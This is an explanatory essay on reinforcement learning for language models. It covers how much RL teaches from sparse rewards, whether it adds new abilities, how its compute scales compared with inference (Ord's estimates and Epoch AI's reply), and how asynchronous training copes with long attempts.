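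### How much a few bits can change

Ord presents the bit counts as upper limits, since a model may not use all the information it receives. Developers can also give partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Ord also notes that much of what pretraining teaches has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while success at a task nearly always matters to someone who wants it done.

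An experiment with random rewards shows that the number of bits in a reward is only loosely related to how much skill a model gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded attempts at arithmetic problems at random, as if by coin toss. They prove that such rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, since training would be the same with a different answer key. Yet one version of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, began at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs.

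The result was very unstable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, and across twelve versions of the model from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from an 11.8-point loss to that 26.8-point gain. On a slightly earlier version that started at 2.5% accuracy, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. Neither kind of reward helped a version from early in pretraining.

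Mao and colleagues explain this by separating the information a model has from the information it can use. A well-posed arithmetic problem already determines its answer, but the model must be able to work it out, and training can improve that ability without supplying any answers. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The gains seem to come from habits the model already had, which the instruction could bring out.

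Other researchers have measured how much of a network RL needs to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched training the whole network in RL on mathematics, even at rank 1, the smallest setting. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which supply at most 320,000 bits, or one per attempt. The model had 8 billion original weights, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 3 million trainable weights, more than enough to store that information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained using RL without supervised fine-tuning, took 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, everything it learned from its rewards would fit in less than a megabyte.

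In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, in a model with 7.6 billion weights. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training every weight raised it to 55.2%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL's performance.

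Their explanation is that RL's signal is sparse but clean. Over many attempts, whatever tends to earn reward accumulates in the update and everything else averages out. A worked answer carries far more information, but nothing in it marks which parts matter, so the model also has to learn the irrelevant details. Both studies used mathematics problems that are short by current standards, and the Qwen model that Morris and colleagues used may have been pretrained on similar problems. An update of 26 bytes is too small to contain a course in mathematics, so it can only work if most of the skill is already in the model.

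These results weaken the argument that RL teaches a model little because it supplies few bits. RL still takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write every attempt. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA saves about a third of the computation in each training pass.

### What RL leaves intact

RL may also do less damage than supervised fine-tuning to what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once with each method. Both methods led to similar performance on the new tasks, but the model's scores on unrelated tests stayed almost unchanged with RL and fell much more with supervised fine-tuning.

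The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model's answers to the new task differed from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. RL reinforces answers that the model already gives sometimes, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised training pulls the model toward whatever answers someone has written. In a toy experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct labels closest to the model's own outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. A faster method could in principle also limit forgetting if its training data stayed close to what the model would write.

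RL only partly protects a model against forgetting, and it can slow learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a small model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but the model adapted to the new task more slowly. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual prompts and found that a model can lose solutions to the same kind of problems RL is training it on. Replaying earlier successful attempts preserved more of those solutions.

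### New abilities or sharper old ones

If a model already has most of the skill, RL may only be making the model more reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem with pass rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of being solved in k attempts, so a problem with a 2% pass rate has a 99% chance of being solved within 256 attempts.

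Suppose a base model has pass rates of 20% and 2% on two problems, and RL changes them to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, which makes the model much more useful, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held across several model families and kinds of task. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can inflate such scores in mathematics, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest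 problems, and found valid reasoning for most of them. They concluded that RL makes models sample good solutions more often without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new ones.

RL does more than "sharpen" a model, even in mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model that solved 10.0% of AIME problems on one attempt with an RL-trained version that solved 19.3%. Sampling the base model in a way that favours its more probable answers didn't improve its score. But when they let the base model write and substituted the RL model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions, they recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's habitual first word, recovered 35% by itself. RL had changed a small number of decisions, most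 of which the base model wouldn't have made just by being more confident.

Whether a skill counts as new also depends on how many attempts the model is given. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, and it has a nearly three in four chance of failing all of 128 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the problem becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model can now solve a problem that looked impossible, although RL has only sharpened skills it already had. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained models on single algebraic operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates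 on the steps, though some individual skills got worse.

Ordinary RL still has trouble with problems that a model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then ran three rounds in which they found problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with RL on harder problems. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. A few worked examples allowed the models to learn through RL from tasks that had previously given no signal, much as the entropy formula would suggest.

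The evidence for new abilities is stronger when models use tools or when the trained model is larger. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 100 questions in which it had to search once to learn what to search for next. Within 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 and the RL-trained model 81, while supervised training on the same problems reduced the number to 73. These differences are only a few questions. *KARL* (2026) reports that an RL-trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model in sixteen, although sixteen attempts are too few to establish the limit of what the base model can do.

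*AuXSpec* (2026), from November, has the clearest result. It trained a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the RL-trained model had solved 96.3%, against 85.7% for the same model before RL. It solved 33 problems that the earlier model hadn't, and missed one that the earlier model had solved. The gap was narrowing by then, as the RL-trained model had few problems left to solve, so more attempts might have narrowed it further.

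The early claim that RL can only sharpen what a base model already does is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it fits many short RL runs on mathematics. Nearly all the models studied are far smaller than the ones leading labs train, and the labs' runs use much more computation.

Ord argues instead that RL can succeed on so little information because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Pretraining on text, by contrast, improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. Ord predicts that as RL takes up more of training, fewer unplanned abilities will appear. The transfer in *Don't Let Gains FADE* was between software tasks, so it doesn't test this prediction. Zhai and colleagues provide a slightly better test. Their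 model solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems both before and after RL training on search questions, but they used only 200 training problems, so much transfer to mathematics would have been surprising.

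## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Developers can spend extra compute on RL during training or on inference, which lets the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared the two using charts OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models, and concluded that extra RL compute improves a model far less than extra inference compute does.

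### Reading OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME problems. One shows accuracy rising with more RL training, and the other shows it rising with more compute spent on each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but both axes are logarithmic and each spans a factor of about 100. A labelled version of the graphs, which Ord added to the essay in November 2025, confirms this.

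With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so it takes twice as many tenfold increases to gain the same 60 points. That makes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL compute. The general rule is:

RL increase needed = (inference increase)²

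By the same rule, ten times more RL compute is worth about three times more inference compute.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points per increase, so 60 points would take about 4,300 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next model, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that rate, 60 points would take about 7,400 times more. Ord made his estimate by measuring lines on a graph, so both numbers are close enough to 10,000.

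Ord looked for the same pattern in how many tokens different models need. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a test of software tasks and a test of science questions. This second comparison is weaker support because OpenAI hasn't published how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so Ord shows only that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

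RL and inference also depend on each other, which is easy to miss when they are treated as alternatives. In an earlier analysis, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built on. RL improved the score a little at the same length of reasoning. Most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, but without RL the model couldn't have made good use of the extra tokens.

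### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) had both estimated that matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring that 1,000 gives an estimate of about a million times more RL compute.

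Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less reliable than the figure of 10,000. Jones's estimate came from programs that play board games. The result also depends heavily on the ratio between the two slopes. It would be about 32,000 if the inference line were 1.5 times as steep as the RL line instead of twice, and about 32 million if it were 2.5 times as steep.

Ord's argument about cost depends less on these numbers. Early reasoning models used so little RL compute that developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. Raising it to 10% increases the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute, an extra 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. The next tenfold increase raises it from 11 to 101, about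 nine times as much.

In July 2025, the AI company xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Grok 4's data centre had 200,000 graphics processors, so a millionfold increase would mean replacing each processor with five data centres of the same size. In October 2025, Ord expected a further tenfold increase in RL compute to bring one more jump in reasoning ability. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, he expected gains to come mainly from longer reasoning.

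Simple arithmetic implies that increases in RL compute will stop being cheap, whatever the slope of the RL line. How much progress would slow afterwards depends on that slope and on whether developers can improve it.

### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, disputed the slope and the long-term cost of longer reasoning. It agreed that extra inference compute is often more efficient than extra RL when a model can already do a task, but added that RL lets models do tasks that no amount of extra reasoning had made possible.

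Its main objection to the figure of 10,000 was that too little data supported it. Ord had estimated slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The labelled version of the o1 chart supplies the missing numbers. The rest of the objection is sound, since the only direct evidence for the RL slope is two training curves from one company on one kind of mathematics problem.

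RL has probably also become more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to save RL compute when it was a tiny part of the total cost. Epoch AI expected that better algorithms, and especially better and more varied tasks, had improved the slope since then. It cited an experiment in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3.

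If the RL line in OpenAI's chart were twice as steep, 100 times more RL compute would improve performance about as much as 100 times more inference compute. But a more efficient method doesn't always have a steeper slope. If it cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, it shifts the whole line but leaves the slope unchanged, so developers would need to keep finding new savings to offset a shallow slope.

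Epoch AI also argued that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year overall. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

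It warned that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do well on tests but tend to be less reliable. Cheaper inference also addresses only part of Ord's argument. Users don't have to pay the high initial price for long, but a developer that wants a more capable model still has to pay to train it.

### Where the curves level off

Epoch AI's example of a steeper slope came from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They describe RL training with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

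R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the model's pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is its pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. An improvement to the training recipe can therefore raise the ceiling, or help the model approach the same ceiling with less compute.

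The table applies the formula to three invented recipes, all with R₀ at 20% and B at 1.

| Processor-hours | Basic recipe (A = 60%, C_mid = 2,000) | Faster recipe (A = 60%, C_mid = 500) | Higher ceiling (A = 70%, C_mid = 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 52% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 56% | 59% | 62% |
| 200,000 | 60% | 60% | 69% |

At 2,000 processor-hours, the recipe with the highest ceiling looks like the worst of the three, so a developer who compared them only in short runs would choose the wrong one for a large run. The basic recipe gains 16 points from each of the first two tenfold increases in compute and only 3 from the next. The middle of its curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart, and Ord presumes that the lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of a similar curve.

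Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours in all. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. They measured progress on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Their largest run took 100,000 processor-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the model's progress in the second half.

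Some of the tested changes raised the ceiling. Developers often use one program to generate attempts and another to update the weights, and small differences in arithmetic can make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A different loss function, the formula that turns scores into updates, also raised it substantially. Larger batches, and attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed training at first but eventually led to better results.

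The choice of base model mattered even more. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute, so RL and pretraining are hard to treat as separate sources of progress.

Other changes mainly affected speed. The most important was to keep generating attempts while the model was being updated, so processors spent less time idle. How the recipe averaged and rescaled scores mattered less.

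Whether a change raises the ceiling depends partly on the rest of the recipe. The team combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 processor-hours. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model once the rest of the recipe was in place, though it still helped the larger one.

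The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, so the ceiling isn't a limit on RL in general. DeepSeek credits most of its recent post-training gains to new tasks and environments, which this experiment held constant. A pass rate also can't exceed 100%, so any pass-rate curve has to level off as the test becomes easy for the model.

Researchers have tested forecasts like these only over small increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fit RL results very well, because the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, after most runs have stopped. Predictions for up to about twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized jump, by contrast, extends a straight line across a millionfold increase in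 compute.

### Forecasts of a slowdown and what followed

Epoch AI had already raised the possibility of a slowdown in May 2025, in *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, using ten times as much compute to train its reasoning. If developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, RL would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs used in total. RL compute could then grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

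Epoch AI's best public reference point was DeepSeek-R1, whose RL training it estimated at about 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest training runs used more than 10^26, at least 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in about seven to eleven months. Epoch AI therefore thought RL compute might reach the scale of the largest runs within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow along with compute growth.

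The starting point was uncertain, because Epoch AI put R1's RL compute at about 20% of its base model's pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. Epoch AI also said that a shortage of good problems could stop the growth in compute earlier, and that better data or algorithms could keep progress fast after that growth slowed.

Progress in AI capabilities showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. When FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% when they introduced it in October 2025, and Anthropic reported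 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Percentages like these can exaggerate changes in the pace of progress, because a test with many problems of similar difficulty can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the previous two years. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

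Epoch AI's forecast about compute may still have been right. Developers rarely publish how much RL compute they use, so its growth could have slowed while better methods kept capabilities rising. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to this explanation in a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

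In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs already exceeded that figure. Anthropic therefore made some of the best models of 2026 without using more training compute than the largest runs of the previous year. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, for producing training data, and for the final training run.

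*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If total training compute also grows fourfold a year, the combined effect is like multiplying compute by 24 each year with unchanged methods. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* explains the general approach, which compares the trend in capabilities with the compute used to train each model and attributes any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better software. Software here includes pretraining, data and RL, so the estimate can't show how much RL contributed.

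Ord's forecast about RL compute also fits Kaplan's figures. A training run of just under 10^26 operations could include more than 100 times as much RL compute as Epoch AI estimated for R1, so developers could have used up most of the cheap increases Ord expected and still kept their runs below that size. But Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled and that inference was the only remaining way to scale compute, and those claims have held up poorly.

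### How much of the gain came from RL

The clearest evidence of how much RL contributes to capabilities comes from comparing models with similar pretraining. Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. As Kaplan notes, this loss doesn't depend on RL. When two models have nearly the same loss but different capabilities, something after pretraining probably made the difference.

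OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, and Anthropic compared them in a post with scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
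| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The gain was smaller for Anthropic's models, with scores rising from 130 to 140.5 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all had a loss of 0.279.

These gains reflect everything that changed after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to measure the effect of reasoning training by comparing pairs of models like these. It found fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, but called its estimates highly uncertain, partly because the models in a pair may differ in other ways.

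Most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025 seems to have come from post-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, and reasoning models account for much of the improvement.

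*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the data as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the sudden fall a delayed improvement. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss.

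The timing makes it hard to credit the 2026 benchmark results to RL. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, some of the improvement after RL comes from the better base model.

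Capability indexes didn't rise faster in 2026 when OpenAI's pretraining sped up. If pretraining was adding more, something else must have been adding less, and that could have been RL. This would fit Ord's forecast, with better pretraining hiding a slowdown in RL. It would also mean that slow RL had limited progress less than the argument assumes.

There are other explanations. A loss measured on OpenAI's own code may not translate into general capability at a constant rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another possible explanation from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Better use of tokens could raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes, and the balance between these two kinds of progress has varied across OpenAI's models.

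Rough calculations from the table show how hard it is to separate the causes. From o1 to o3, RL compute increased tenfold and the score rose 6.5 points. If each further tenfold increase added as much, the 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 16,000 times more RL compute. More RL of the kind used for o3 is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gain, but better RL might explain much of it. An estimate based on pretraining loss doesn't match the gain either. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would add about 50 points, nearly twice the actual gain.

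METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025, and thought that AI assistance with research probably drove much of the change, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause, that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, RL raised the pace at both companies, and OpenAI's progress then continued at a roughly steady rate instead of quickly slowing down.

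Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. To measure RL's share directly, a developer would have to train the same base model with different amounts of RL and test each version with the same limit on reasoning. Khatri and colleagues have published that kind of data for their own models, but leading labs often keep their training curves confidential.

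## How long each attempt takes and what can be simulated

More compute does little to speed up a single attempt. A model writes tokens one after another, because each one depends on the text before it, and a program usually can't score the result until the attempt ends. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of one million tokens takes about 2.8 hours. If each update needs new attempts from the latest version of the model, 1,000 updates take about 116 days, not counting time for tests or the updates themselves. With twice as many processors, the model could make twice as many attempts at once, but the 1,000 updates would still take about 116 days.

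Attempts of this length used to be unusual. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, written in 2025, Lambert estimated that typical attempts at mathematics and coding problems took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and that the harder tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes more than eleven days.

### Training without waiting for every attempt

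In the simplest kind of RL, the model makes a batch of attempts and the update starts when the last one finishes. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generating attempts takes 50% to 80% of each training step. The longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median, so most processors finish early and sit idle.

Spreading the same attempts over more processors doesn't speed them up much. A processor generating text spends most of its time moving data from memory, so it can write many answers at once almost as quickly as a few. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that one processor's total output rose almost in proportion to the number of answers it was writing at once, up to about 128, so splitting 64 answers between two processors saves little time.

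Asynchronous training removes much of the idle time. One group of processors keeps making attempts while another updates the model using whichever attempts have finished. *GLM-5* (2026) describes such a system for training agents, and *MintAct* (2026) describes one for a model that operates apps and websites through the screen. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a cheaper version in which the same processors alternate between the two jobs. It was about twice as fast as waiting for every attempt to finish before updating the model.

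Developers also have to decide what to do with unfinished attempts when new weights arrive. PipelineRL swaps in the new weights and lets the model continue each attempt where it left off. On 128 processors, this reached the same scores about twice as fast as a conventional system. But the model's stored representation of the earlier text still comes from the old weights. The program can recompute it, which takes longer as attempts grow, or keep using the slightly outdated version, as PipelineRL does.

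DORA instead runs several versions of the model at once, and each attempt finishes with the version that started it. On 128 processors, it trained 2.12 times as fast as a system that waited for every attempt, but only 1.11 times as fast as one that continued unfinished attempts with new weights. Meituan also uses an extended version of DORA to train agents that take many turns, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026).

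Speedups look larger when researchers measure only the time spent generating attempts. In a run with 4,096 processors, DORA made this stage up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks. If a training step takes 100 minutes and generating attempts takes 60 of them, making that stage six times as fast saves 50 minutes, so the whole step is only twice as fast.

A model can learn before an attempt is over if it has a critic, a second network that reads the unfinished attempt and estimates its eventual score. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), researchers at ByteDance let a model write up to 24,000 tokens per answer but paused it every 8,000 to update it. Training took 60% less time than with ordinary PPO to reach the same accuracy on AIME problems. However, the critic's mistakes can mislead the model, and the critic needs finished attempts to learn from, which would be very few on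 a task that takes months.

Faster generation is the only one of these remedies that shortens each attempt. At 1,000 tokens per second, the million-token attempt takes 17 minutes and the 1,000 updates take 12 days. Developers can speed up each attempt by running fewer at once on each processor, but then each processor produces fewer tokens in total. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that DeepSeek made the opposite choice in 2025, serving its models at only 20 tokens per second to fit more users onto scarce chips. At that speed, a million tokens take 14 hours.

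Most of these methods reduce the same idle time, so combining them doesn't multiply their speedups. Once the processors are busy, developers need a different kind of improvement to double the speed again.

### Learning from an older model's attempts

Asynchronous training also changes the 116-day calculation, because developers can make several updates while an attempt is still running. When the attempt ends, the model learns from text that an older version wrote, and the number of updates in between is called the lag. If training still works with a lag of K updates and each attempt takes T hours, developers can make an update every T / K hours. The table shows how long 1,000 updates would take, assuming that the developer has enough processors and that the updates are quick.

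| Time per attempt | No lag | Lag of 8 updates | Lag of 64 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 116 days | 14 days | 1.8 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 125 days | 16 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 109 days |

The acceptable lag depends on the training method. In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning, a London RL company, said that in the company's experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally fine. At that limit, million-token attempts are manageable, but week-long ones are far too slow.

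Lag is a problem because the older model would have made different choices from the current one. Training programs correct for this by weighting each attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the older model was. These weights can be extreme for long attempts. If the current model gives each of 10,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the older model did, the whole attempt becomes about 22,000 times more likely.

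A few attempts can then dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 64 attempts of equal weight, the effective sample size is 64. If one attempt has a weight of 50 and the other 63 each have a weight of 1, it falls to about 5, so the update is nearly as noisy as one based on five attempts. In one run with a lag of ten updates and an older correction method, the effective sample size collapsed and the model's accuracy fell abruptly.

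Huang and colleagues make each update smaller when the effective sample size falls, and choose the baseline they subtract from scores to reduce noise. On mathematics problems with tools, their method with a lag of two updates matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105. On shorter problems, it remained stable with a lag of up to 128 updates, though their largest model had only 7 billion weights.

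In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found another problem with old attempts. The training program judges each step by how the attempt went afterwards, but the older model wrote that part too. A better model might have recovered from a mistake that the older one couldn't. Their method corrects both the weights and these judgments, and was 1.7 times as fast as PPO that waits for every attempt. Its advantage persisted at a lag of 64 updates. On a search task, it stayed stable while most of the asynchronous methods they compared it with collapsed late in training.

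Some developers set a limit on lag instead. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes discarding attempts that span too many versions of the model. This risks discarding mostly long attempts, which developers need for training on long tasks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gentler approach, dropping only the tokens that are too old and training on the rest.

The evidence suggests that waiting for million-token attempts needn't hold back a developer with enough processors. But an attempt can't be scored until it is finished, even with a perfect correction for lag. Piché and colleagues point out that once processors are plentiful, generation speed and delays in the environment set the limit.

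### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a puzzle in a 2026 essay contest, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. As tasks get longer, a model might have to work for days to get one score, so it should learn less from each unit of compute. Yet progress had stayed fast and possibly sped up.

Growth in compute accounts for part of this. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it. Figures from 2025 in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* show that the length AI agents could manage had doubled every seven months since 2019 (3.3-fold a year) and every four months since 2024 (8-fold a year). Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so if attempts lengthened in proportion to tasks, developers could keep up with the slower trend, but at the faster rate the number of attempts they could run would halve each year. Newer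 models also need fewer tokens for the same work, as Epoch AI's comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5.2 showed, so the shortfall is probably smaller.

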